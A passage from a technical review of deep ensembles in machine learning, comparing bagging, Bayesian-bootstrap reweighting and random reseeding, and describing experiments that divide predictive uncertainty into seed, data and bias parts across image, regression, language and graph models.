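Lee and colleagues also trained ensembles whose members shared their early layers and then split into separate branches, one per member. On ImageNet, the best of these versions of Network in Network reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for fully separate members, and each branch was two to three points more accurate than a separately trained network. This was the reverse of the bagging result, since the members had more in common but were more accurate, and the ensemble improved. With CaffeNet, however, sharing the first five layers lowered accuracy to 55.3%, below that of a single network.

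Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who wanted good uncertainty estimates rather than high accuracy, also observed that bagging made performance worse. They attributed this to the many local minima of a neural network. Reseeding already makes the members differ, so bootstrap sampling isn't needed for diversity and leaves each member with fewer distinct examples.

### Whether the missing examples are to blame

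A bootstrap sample contains only about 63.2% of the distinct examples, along with many duplicates. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the missing examples from that of the duplicates by training on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the full set. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with bootstrap samples, which suggests that the missing images were the main cause of the drop.

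Varied training data might still have a benefit that the loss of examples was hiding. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested this by adjusting for the percentage of distinct examples. Even then, bootstrap ensembles of deep networks had no advantage over simpler baselines.

A researcher can equalize the number of distinct examples that members of the two ensembles see, either by cutting the seed ensemble's dataset to 63.2% of its size or by drawing larger bootstrap samples. A sample of $cN$ draws from $N$ examples contains about $1-e^{-c}$ of them, so tripling the number of draws from $N$ to $3N$ raises the share from 63.2% to 95%. If missing examples were the bootstrap ensemble's only disadvantage, it should outperform the seed ensemble after either change.

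The result of Nixon and colleagues therefore rules out a large hidden benefit from resampling in the settings they tested. It is consistent with the finding that missing examples cause the damage, because a bootstrap ensemble that only catches up with its baseline has recovered from that damage without any further gain. Larger samples are a limited test, however, because restoring the missing examples also removes much of what makes the members' data different. With $3N$ draws, two members share about 90% of the dataset, compared with 40% for ordinary bootstrap samples.

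### Reweighting examples instead of dropping them

The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every training example but gives each one a random weight. Each member's weights add up to a fixed total, and all ways of dividing that total are equally likely. In *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, Wu and Williamson (2024) compared this method with ordinary seed ensembles on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

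Each ensemble had four small convolutional networks, and both methods used the same four sets of initial weights. Wu and Williamson trained every network until it classified all of its training images correctly, and then for 1,000 more passes through the data. Accuracy on MNIST was 99.33% for the seed ensemble and 99.17% for the reweighted one. On Fashion-MNIST it was 91.52% and 91.21%. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the gaps are 16 and 31 images.

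The reweighted ensemble was slightly better calibrated, meaning that its confidence was closer to its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.41 on MNIST, and 2.01 instead of 2.32 on Fashion-MNIST. When Wu and Williamson started both methods from an already trained seed ensemble, these differences nearly vanished. Accuracy was identical on MNIST and differed by two images on Fashion-MNIST.

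They have a theoretical explanation for why the weights matter so little. Suppose that a network classifies an example correctly with margin $m$, the amount by which the correct class leads, and that the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. An example with weight $w$ then contributes

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

so the weight has the same effect as shifting the margin by $\ln w$. A network that already fits all its data can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its outputs, which makes every margin grow. Tripling an example's weight shifts its margin by 1.1, which is substantial when the margin is 2 and negligible when it is 100. In the limit, training settles on a solution that doesn't depend on the weights. Wu and Williamson prove a version of this for networks that can fit their data perfectly, under certain conditions on the architecture and with only weak penalties on large weights.

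The equivalence holds only in that limit. Wu and Williamson suggest that the weights may still lead a network to a different solution early in training, or slow its training, and either effect could account for the small gaps they found. The proof also does not apply to a model too small to fit its data. Such a model makes errors somewhere, and the weights affect where, so the members' disagreement does reflect something about the data.

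Wu and Williamson conclude that resampling has to introduce new examples to make a difference. They blended pairs of training images, for instance 70% of one and 30% of another, and divided the labels in the same proportion. They trained every member on its own random blends as well as on the originals. This raised ensemble accuracy from 96.8% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.3% to 86.0% on CIFAR-100, but it improved single networks by about as much.

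| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 96.12 | 80.82 |
| Four members, ordinary training | 96.83 | 83.28 |
| Gain from ensembling | 0.71 | 2.46 |
| One network, with blended images | 97.27 | 83.56 |
| Four members, with blended images | 97.77 | 85.98 |
| Gain from ensembling | 0.50 | 2.42 |

Combining four members helped slightly less with the blended images than without them. So the blends seem to have helped by producing better members, and there is no sign in these figures that the blends made the members' errors more independent.

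### Regression and confidence intervals

A regression network predicts a number, such as the price of a house, rather than a class. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) compared ensembles on eight standard regression datasets. They studied confidence intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value of the function with a stated probability. Checking such an interval requires knowing the true function.

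They therefore built simulations. For each dataset, they fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, and treated its predictions as the truth. A second forest set the amount of noise for each input. They used these two forests to generate 100 new versions of each dataset, then trained ensembles of five small networks, each with three hidden layers, on every version.

The naive bootstrap, in which each network gets an ordinary bootstrap sample, had a higher prediction error than the seed ensemble on all eight datasets, often by about 20%. Sluijterman and colleagues had expected this, since each member effectively trains on less data. But they also objected to the seed ensemble, because its members share any error that came from the particular labels in the dataset.

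They solve this by keeping the seed ensemble for the predictions and estimating the effect of the labels separately. They first train each member $i$ in the usual way, saving a copy of the network 70% of the way through. The fully trained member gives predictions $\hat f_i(x)$ and an estimate of the noise at every input. They then create new labels by adding simulated noise to the member's own predictions, and repeat the last 30% of training from the saved copy with these labels. This gives a second version of the member, with predictions $\tilde f_i(x)$.

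Restarting late matters. A network trained from scratch on the new labels would probably reach a different local minimum, which would mix the effect of the seed with that of the labels. From the saved copy it is likely to stay near the same minimum, so the change in its predictions should come mostly from the labels. Averaged over the $M$ members, the squared change estimates the variance due to the data:

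$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\tilde f_i(x)-\hat f_i(x)\big)^2.$$

The ordinary variance between the original members estimates the seed part, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}(x)$. The confidence interval is then

$$\bar f(x) \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}(x) + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}(x)}{M}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean prediction and $t$ depends on the confidence level and the number of members.

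For example, five members might have a shared error variance of 0.6, all of it due to the labels, and an individual variance of 0.4. For an 80% interval, $t$ is about 1.53, so the interval extends about 1.26 on either side of the mean. An interval based only on the members' expected disagreement of 0.32 would extend about 0.87.

Sluijterman and colleagues scored the intervals by counting, at each test input, how often an 80% interval contained the true value across 100 simulations. The table converts their scores into the typical distance of these rates from 80%, in percentage points (the square root of the average squared distance). A perfect method would score 0.

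| Dataset | Modified bootstrap | Seed ensemble | Naive bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 28 | 33 | 42 |
| Concrete | 16 | 29 | 57 |
| Energy | 20 | 26 | 61 |
| Kin8nm | 9 | 8 | 79 |
| Naval | 14 | 19 | 77 |
| Power | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| Yacht | 33 | 37 | 47 |
| Wine | 9 | 16 | 29 |

The modified bootstrap beat the seed ensemble on seven of the eight datasets. The two methods made identical predictions, but the bootstrap took about 30% longer to train. Its intervals were also wider, as expected if the seed ensemble leaves out part of the uncertainty.

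The naive bootstrap's scores are too poor to explain easily by lower accuracy alone. Its score of 79 on Kin8nm means that its intervals almost never contained the true value, although on average they were nearly as wide as the seed ensemble's (0.12 compared with 0.14). Something besides the missing examples may have gone wrong. Comparing the modified bootstrap with the seed ensemble is more informative, because both use the same predictions and differ only in the interval.

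The method estimates part of the shared error without an outside measure of quality, so it has to assume that the labels contain Gaussian noise and that the network's predictions are close enough to the truth to generate realistic new labels. At inputs where every member misses the true function in the same direction, the simulated labels contain the same error. Sluijterman and colleagues found such inputs in the Boston simulation and attribute some of the remaining poor coverage to them.

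They also measured how much the labels contribute to the variance as the dataset grows, using simulated data based on a large protein dataset. They trained 50 networks on the same labels and another 50 on freshly generated labels, and attributed the difference in variance to the data. This part was the larger one with fewer than about 5,000 training examples, and it remained significant well beyond that. This is some evidence that seed ensembles miss more of the variance when data are scarce, though these networks were tiny by current standards.

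### Initial weights and data order in language models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to pretrain language models when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They trained models with 300 million weights on 16 passes over 200 million tokens (word fragments). An ensemble of three such models had a lower loss on held-out text than they predicted for a single model of unlimited size trained with their best single-model settings.

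Kim and colleagues normally used ensemble members that differed in both initial weights and data order. To see which mattered, they also trained models that differed in only one. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling, and varying data order helped somewhat more than varying initial weights.

The members that differed only in data order started from identical weights and saw the same text. Each kept its own shuffled order through all 16 passes. This difference alone led them to usefully different solutions, so a seed ensemble doesn't need different starting points. The result resembles the last column of Lee and colleagues' table, where adding a second source of randomness usually changed little.

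The losses of single models varied in a similar way. Over five runs per condition, the standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The ensemble losses are better evidence, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation and two models with equal losses can still make quite different predictions.

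This experiment did not test the effect of giving members different text, because a reshuffled dataset contains every example of the original. A language-model counterpart to the trial of Lee and colleagues would compare reshuffled members with members trained on bootstrap samples of the same documents. Each bootstrap sample would omit over a third of the distinct documents, which could easily make the members worse when text is scarce.

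### Where resampling does better

Bagging is most useful where reseeding has no effect. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend it for models such as logistic regression, whose training is a convex optimisation problem, where every local minimum is also a global one. Lee and colleagues consider bagging's loss of distinct examples acceptable for shallow models, because random initial weights do not produce enough diversity in them.

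Decision trees, the classic case, make predictions through a series of questions about the input. Standard training picks the question that best divides the examples at each step, so the same data normally yield the same tree. Changing a few examples, however, can alter a question near the top and, with it, every question below. Random forests combine bagging with a random choice of which features each question may use. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite later work that found bagging unnecessary even for trees if the choice of questions is random enough. On this account, the need for bagging depends on whether training already contains enough randomness of its own.

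Resampling can also be worthwhile when labels are noisier for some inputs than for others. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) analyses a linear model with this kind of noise. Each ensemble member includes a random prior function, a fixed random function that represents a guess made before seeing any data. With suitable settings, adding the bootstrap makes the members exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Without the bootstrap, the members' distribution stays at least a minimum distance from the posterior, and that distance depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

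The same paper argues that Nixon and colleagues got a negative result because they used small ensembles on problems with little noise, and that they scored predictions one input at a time. The objection about noise seems especially relevant to reward models, because human annotators often contradict each other. But an exact result for a linear model doesn't show that the benefit would carry over to a large network.

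### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The trials by Lee and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, and the comparison of reweighted with reseeded members, scored ensembles on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. These scores are a fair basis for choosing an ensemble to deploy on such data, but they don't reliably show whether its members will disagree on a new kind of input. In the hospital example, accuracy on human X-rays would not show whether five networks disagree when someone uploads an X-ray of a dog's leg.

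A bagged ensemble could do worse than a reseeded one on the first test but better on the second, since its weaker members might also disagree more on strange images. The two-weight model gives no reason to expect this, because resampling in that model added no variance along the direction missing from the data. In a deep network, however, the training data also affect which features the network uses on a strange image, so the question has to be tested by measurement.

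Wu and Williamson tested their blended-image ensembles on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. Accuracy fell less than for the ordinary seed ensemble, and at a given strength, predictions were more uncertain when training put more weight on blended images. However, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the pooled prediction. Training on blended labels teaches every member to be less confident, so the higher entropy does not necessarily come from greater disagreement.

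Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using their confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though the intervals tend to widen where data are sparse. Noisy labels in a region can also widen the intervals there. They also expect the method's assumptions to fail far from the training data, so a narrow interval there is no evidence that the prediction is right.

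## Experiments that divide uncertainty into a seed part and a data part

Researchers can use a nested experiment to measure how much uncertainty comes from the random seed and how much from the training data. They draw several datasets, train networks with several seeds on each, and compare the variation between datasets with the variation between seeds on the same dataset. Accuracy on held-out examples shows only whether a seed ensemble or a resampled one predicts better, not how much uncertainty each source contributes.

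### Model, data and training procedure

In 2021, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* divided the epistemic error of a prediction into three parts. For one input, let $f^*$ be the best possible prediction and $h^*$ the prediction of the best network of the chosen design. Let $\hat h^*$ be the prediction of the network that fits the training data best, and $\hat h$ that of the network training actually produces. Then

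$$\hat h - f^* = \underbrace{(h^* - f^*)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(\hat h^* - h^*)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{(\hat h - \hat h^*)}_{\text{procedure}}.$$

The model part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of network, the data part from having a single finite sample, and the procedural part from the random seed. The paper treats the model part as usually negligible, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function.

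*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) keeps these three parts and adds a fourth for inputs from a different source than the training data. It classifies the seed and data parts as statistical because they vanish with unlimited data and perfect training. Model bias is systematic and persists until someone corrects the model's assumptions.

Nested experiments are expensive, because ten datasets with ten seeds each require a hundred networks. The 2021 paper offers a shortcut for estimating how much a seed ensemble's pooled prediction would vary. Suppose the seed contributes $\tau^2$ to the variance of one network's prediction and the data contribute $\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The pooled prediction of $m$ reseeded networks then has variance $\sigma^2/n + \tau^2/m$. Now cut the data into $m$ disjoint parts and train one network on each. Each network sees $n/m$ examples,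 so the variance of its prediction is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2}{n} + \tau^2 = m\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

Dividing the variance between these $m$ networks by $m$ gives the quantity we want. We can therefore use a resampled ensemble to measure the uncertainty of a seed ensemble, even if nobody would use the resampled one for predictions.

The shortcut assumes that the seed part is independent of the data and stays the same when each network sees fewer examples. In a June 2023 note, the three researchers who wrote the paper said it was too restrictive to assume either that the two parts are uncorrelated or that training adds the same average bias on every dataset. Their follow-up paper, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023), relies on the theory of very wide networks instead.

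### Splitting mutual information

Jain and Bates divided uncertainty into a seed part and a data part for classifiers. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. Jain and Bates compute their bootstrap estimate as the mutual information of a set of networks, each trained on the training examples with its own random weights.

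Each network's prediction depends on its weighted dataset $D$ and its seed $s$, so write it as $p(D,s)$. Its average over seeds is $\bar p(D)$. Adding and subtracting the entropy of $\bar p(D)$ splits the estimate exactly in two:

$$I_{\text{boot}} = \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_D\,\bar p(D)\big) - \mathbb{E}_D\,H\big(\bar p(D)\big)}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\Big[H\big(\bar p(D)\big) - \mathbb{E}_s\,H\big(p(D,s)\big)\Big]}_{\text{seed part}}.$$

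Suppose two networks trained on one weighted dataset give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 that an X-ray shows a broken bone, and two trained on another give 0.5 and 0.1. The overall average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The averages for the two datasets are 0.7 and 0.3, each with an entropy of 0.611. The four separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.509. The data part is 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats, and the seed part is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102, for a total of 0.184.

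An ordinary seed ensemble gives the same expression as the seed part, except that its networks are trained on the full, unweighted data. Jain and Bates trained $B$ networks on the full data, then drew $B$ sets of data weights and trained $B$ networks with each. This required 110 networks per task with $B=10$, and 20 on ImageNet, where they used $B=4$.

They ran the experiment on four tasks. For CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) and ImageNet (1.28 million, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels), they trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, from scratch. The third task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones with only 900 training images. They passed each image through a pretrained network and trained a small new network on the 2,048 numbers it produced. For AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles in four categories, they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model.

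| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Seed ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first two columns of numbers are slopes of best-fitting lines through the test inputs. A slope of 0.21 means the seed part makes up about 83% of the total, and a slope of 0.55 means about 65%. The rank correlation would be 1 if the seed ensemble ranked the test inputs by uncertainty in the same order as the seed part.

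Jain and Bates conclude that seed ensembles estimate uncertainty well because they capture the larger part of it. They add that a developer who wants to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data.

### Seed noise in the data part

The calculation overestimates the data part when there are few seeds per dataset. Even if the weights made no difference, the average of ten reseeded networks would differ a little from the average of another ten, and the calculation would count that difference as an effect of the data. Jain and Bates replace every expectation in the formula with a plain average and describe no correction for this overestimate.

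We can approximate the error because mutual information is roughly proportional to variance when predictions do not differ too much. The average of $B$ networks retains $1/B$ of the seed variance, so the measured ratio of the data part to the seed part is too high by about $1/B$, which is 0.10 for three of the tasks and 0.25 for ImageNet.

| Task | Measured ratio | Seed noise, $1/B$ | Ratio after subtraction |
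|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The correction strengthens the main finding, since the seed part now makes up 69% to 90% of the total. It also removes much of the apparent difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

However, enlarging the ensemble helps only up to a point. These ratios describe a single network, and averaging five networks divides the seed part by five. If one network's seed part is 1, averaging reduces it to 0.2, while the data part stays at 0.11 on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on ImageNet, 0.32 on AG News and 0.45 on skin lesions. In three of the four tasks, an ensemble of the usual size would therefore have more uncertainty left from the data than from the seeds, and the members' disagreement does not include the data part.

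### Conditions that affect the ratio

Jain and Bates drew their example weights from a Dirichlet distribution, as in the Bayesian bootstrap. These weights drop no examples, but they lower accuracy somewhat because an average that uses them is as noisy as a plain average over half as many examples. Single networks trained with the weights classified 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 83% for those trained without them. On ImageNet, the figures were 51% and 55%.

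The choice of weights may also make the data part too small. Wu and Williamson found that example weights have little influence on a network that already fits all its data and keeps training. A nested experiment on such networks would give a small data part even if a fresh dataset would change their predictions a lot. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that the weights did matter there, but Jain and Bates didn't repeat the nested experiment with ordinary bootstrap samples, which would have shown how much the choice of weights affects the ratio.

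Short training probably enlarged the seed part on CIFAR-10. Training lasted only 15 passes through the data, and averaging ten networks raised accuracy from 83% to 89%. Wu and Williamson's fully trained networks had a mean accuracy of about 96%, and an ensemble of four added only 0.7 points. Undertrained networks can differ more by chance, so the low ratio on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to well-trained classifiers.

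Pretraining was constant in the two tasks with pretrained networks. Every AG News classifier started from the same TinyBERT weights, with only a new final layer, and every skin-lesion classifier received the same 2,048 numbers for a given image. If the pretrained network misses a feature of a lesion, every classifier misses it too, whatever its seed and example weights, and the resulting error is in neither the seed part nor the data part. The ratios for these tasks therefore do not measure how much the predictions would vary if someone repeated the pretraining.

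A more basic problem is that the theorem behind the bootstrap estimate applies where the seed part is negligible. It assumes that a single setting of the network's weights is correct and that training very nearly reaches the optimum for each weighted dataset. Under these assumptions, different seeds reach practically the same weights, and with enough data almost all of the estimate is the data part. In the experiments, however, the seed part was roughly two to five times as large as the data part. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the seed part equals the Bayesian uncertainty it is supposed to estimate.

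The high rank correlations do not show that disagreement tracks real uncertainty. They compare the disagreement among reseeded networks trained on the full data with the disagreement among those trained on weighted data, and the two should be similar even if neither does.

A side experiment on handwritten digits weakly supports the main experiment's result. Jain and Bates trained one network and imitated 100 bootstrap networks without retraining, using influence functions, which approximate how the weights would change if an example counted for more or less. The resulting uncertainty was about a tenth of an estimate from dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. They suspect the difference comes from the missing seed variation. But they adjusted only the last two layers, and the size of a dropout estimate depends on the chosen dropout rate.

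### Settings with a larger data part

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, reached the opposite result for wide networks with one hidden layer. They used the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{seed part}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data part}},$$

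and trained 100 networks at each width, with ten training samples and ten seeds on each. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the seed part shrank as the networks became wider, once they were large enough to fit their data. The data part rose slowly and levelled off, and in the widest networks it made up most of the variance.

Several differences could explain why Jain and Bates found the reverse. Neal and colleagues used shallow networks and generally kept training them long after they fitted every training example. They also note that variance did not follow the same trend when they varied depth instead of width. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

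*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* uses simulations to show how much the ratio can vary with a single kind of network. The target was a sum of sine functions, one for each input variable, plus noise. The table gives estimated variances at one test input, in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Input variables | Training examples | Seed part | Data part | Data part relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
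| 2 | 200 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 200 | 35 | 17 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 33 | 4 | 0.12 |

More examples shrank the data part and left the seed part almost unchanged. More input variables increased both, but the seed part grew much faster. A seed ensemble could therefore capture most of this variance or less than a fifth of it, depending on the problem.

The same paper reports that the seed part was larger than the data part on five real regression datasets, and about 45 times as large on the Boston housing data. However, each comparison used a single test input, the average of all the inputs in the dataset. This point is in the middle of the data, and the ratio may be quite different near the edge.

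Studies of test scores usually find that data matter more than seeds. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance in a model's score as bootstrapping the data. Changing the data order had about the same effect as changing the initial weights. Each bootstrap also changed which examples were left for testing, which adds to the variance attributed to the data.

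*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment crossed three separate batches of training data with eight seeds, in three settings. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the final score, and the batch accounted for 48% in the hardest setting. Three batches are too few to estimate a variance well, but the seed's effect was small in all three settings.

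These results are consistent with Jain and Bates, because a score can stay the same while individual predictions change. Two networks that each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 images have equal accuracy even if they fail on entirely different images. A new seed can correct the predictions for some images and introduce errors on about as many others, which leaves accuracy almost unchanged even though the members disagree. The variance of scores is therefore useful for deciding how many repetitions a benchmark needs, while deciding which X-rays to send to a doctor requires the variance of each prediction.

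### Bias common to every dataset and seed

Even a perfect estimate of both parts omits any error that every seed and every dataset produces. Jiménez and colleagues measured that error on their synthetic curve, where the true answer is known. They generated examples from

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4,$$

so the noise grows with $x$ as the oscillations die out. As a reference, they drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks with different initial weights on each. They then compared the 200 networks with ensembles that had only one dataset to learn from. In the bootstrap ensembles, each member's sample was 60% of the size of that dataset.

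The standard loss for a network that predicts both a height $\hat f$ and a noise variance $v$ is

$$\frac{(y-\hat f)^2}{2v} + \frac{\ln v}{2}.$$

If the predicted height is off by $b$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance between the labels and the prediction is $\sigma^2 + b^2$. The loss is lowest when $v$ equals this average, so the network's noise estimate includes its own squared error. With a true noise variance of 0.01 and an error of 0.5, $v$ would be 0.26. The same applies to a network trained on a bootstrap sample.

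The table shows averages over the test set for 100 and 500 training examples. Variance is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, bias is the deviation of the predictions from the true curve, and excess noise is the gap between the estimated and true noise.

| | Training examples | Variance | Bias | Excess noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference networks | 100 | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.248 |
| Seed ensemble | 100 | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.235 |
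| Bootstrap ensemble | 100 | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.239 |
| Reference networks | 500 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Seed ensemble | 500 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 500 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0.131 |

The bias is still larger than the variance after it is squared to put both in the same units. The square of the average bias is a conservative figure, since it cannot exceed the average squared bias. For the seed ensemble with 100 examples it is 0.022, about three times the variance, and for the bootstrap ensemble it is 0.016, more than twice the variance. Both ensembles therefore gave low estimates of epistemic uncertainty while making larger systematic errors, and both overestimated the noise by about the same amount. More data reduced this overestimate on average, but Jiménez and colleagues found that it persisted where the curve oscillates.

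The bootstrap ensemble's variance was also no larger than the seed ensemble's, so resampling did not recover the missing data part of the uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues argue, partly in reply to Jain and Bates, that a bootstrap sample can contain only values already in the dataset and that its variance is approximate for a finite sample.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. Jiménez and colleagues report that the seed part is larger than the data part at almost every input here too. If so, a seed ensemble should capture more than half of the reference variance, but in the table it captures about a sixth with 100 examples and under a third with 500. A few inputs with very large variances may dominate the averages. The estimates also varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.011 for the seed ensemble's estimate of 0.007.

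In their second experiment, Jain and Bates trained networks to predict the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 disjoint subsets and trained five networks on each, using different seeds. The average variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was the seed part and 0.0033 the data part, so the ratio of data part to seed part was 0.34. With only five seeds per subset, seed noise accounts for at least 0.2 of that 0.34. The result supports their main finding without relying on reweighted copies of one dataset, because the subsets contain different trips.

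A seed ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a variance of 0.0083, which is 86% of the seed part and 64% of the total. A bootstrap ensemble had a variance of 0.0082, so resampling the training data again made almost no difference, even though the variance between disjoint subsets shows that the choice of training data contributes to the uncertainty.

The taxi data provide weaker evidence that bias inflates the noise estimate. The true noise is unknown, so Jiménez and colleagues used the average estimate of five networks trained on all the trips, 0.1218, as a reference. The small seed ensemble's estimate was 0.1222, and the bootstrap ensemble's was 0.1127. The seed ensemble's estimate differed more from the reference on trips where the models had more bias. But the reference networks may make some of the same errors as the ensembles, and the comparison cannot reveal those.

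Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and this follows directly from their results. They also recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. That is too strong as a general rule, because in the two-weight model a developer can make the disagreement as large as they like by choosing larger initial weights.

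## Measurements of how alike separately trained networks become

Researchers can measure how much reseeded networks differ by comparing their weights and their predictions on the same inputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) did this with image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles* to find out why a new random initialization is enough to make a good ensemble. They compared independently trained networks with substitutes from a single training run, which take less compute.

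### Comparing weights and comparing functions

Fort and colleagues compared two networks' weights by treating each network's weights as one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They compared the networks' functions by measuring the share of test images that the two networks labeled differently.

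Comparing networks by their weights alone would be misleading. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight vector but not the network's output on any input. The units in a 64-unit layer can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways, all of which give the same function.

On CIFAR-10, the weight vectors of independently trained networks were almost perpendicular, and their predictions differed too. Networks saved at different points of one training run were much more alike on both measures.

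Fort and colleagues then generated new networks from a single trained one by moving its weights in random directions, applying dropout, or drawing weights from one of two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. Some of the new networks had weights far from the original's, but their predictions stayed close to the original's.

Less accurate networks disagree more often simply because they make more mistakes. Two ten-class classifiers with 64% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 58% of images, while two with 90% accuracy would disagree on about 19%. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Independently trained networks had a better combination of diversity and accuracy than any of the four substitutes, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more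 powerful networks.

Networks trained from different random seeds reach different local minima, so they can differ more from one another than networks sampled around a single minimum. They can still have most of their errors in common.

### Graph networks that compute nearly the same function

Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another or atoms joined by bonds. In the most common design, message passing, each layer updates an item's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained seed ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

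One study of graph ensembles measured how much more probability an ensemble gives to the correct answer than a single network does. In the image-recognition work it cites, the gain is around 20%. The graph ensembles gained less than 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, with a best case of about 14%. Ensembles of ten networks gave virtually the same results.

Most of the small gain in regression did not come from the members' disagreement. Each network predicted both a value and a noise variance. Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its uncertainty with the variance from one randomly chosen member. This did nearly as well as the full ensemble on two of the three datasets in this test.

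The members made almost the same predictions, but their weights differed. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, the resulting network generally performed worse than a single member. Averaging nearly identical weights should not hurt performance.

On CiteSeer, a citation graph of scientific papers, a single network classified 71.0% of the test papers correctly and the ensemble 71.1%. Since the members' predictions were almost identical, they must have made largely the same mistakes on the other 29%.

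The ensemble was badly overconfident when predicting traffic speeds on a road network. Its typical error was 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a baseline that predicts the same average speed and variance everywhere. But its loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, was 2.39, worse than the baseline's 1.37. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network had a loss of 1.32, so message passing does not rule out useful uncertainty estimates.

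Vieira and colleagues attribute the collapse to smoothing. Message passing mixes information between neighbouring nodes, which tends to make the predictions for those nodes similar. If all members also fit the labelled nodes, their predictions for the nodes in between can't differ much.

They make this precise with the Dirichlet energy, which in its simplest form is the sum of squared differences in prediction across all links:

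$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

Suppose that every member fits the labelled nodes exactly and that the members' average energy is at most $\rho$. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ be the lowest energy of any function that fits the labels. The variance between members, added up over all nodes, then satisfies

$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is small if some nodes have only a weak connection to labelled ones.

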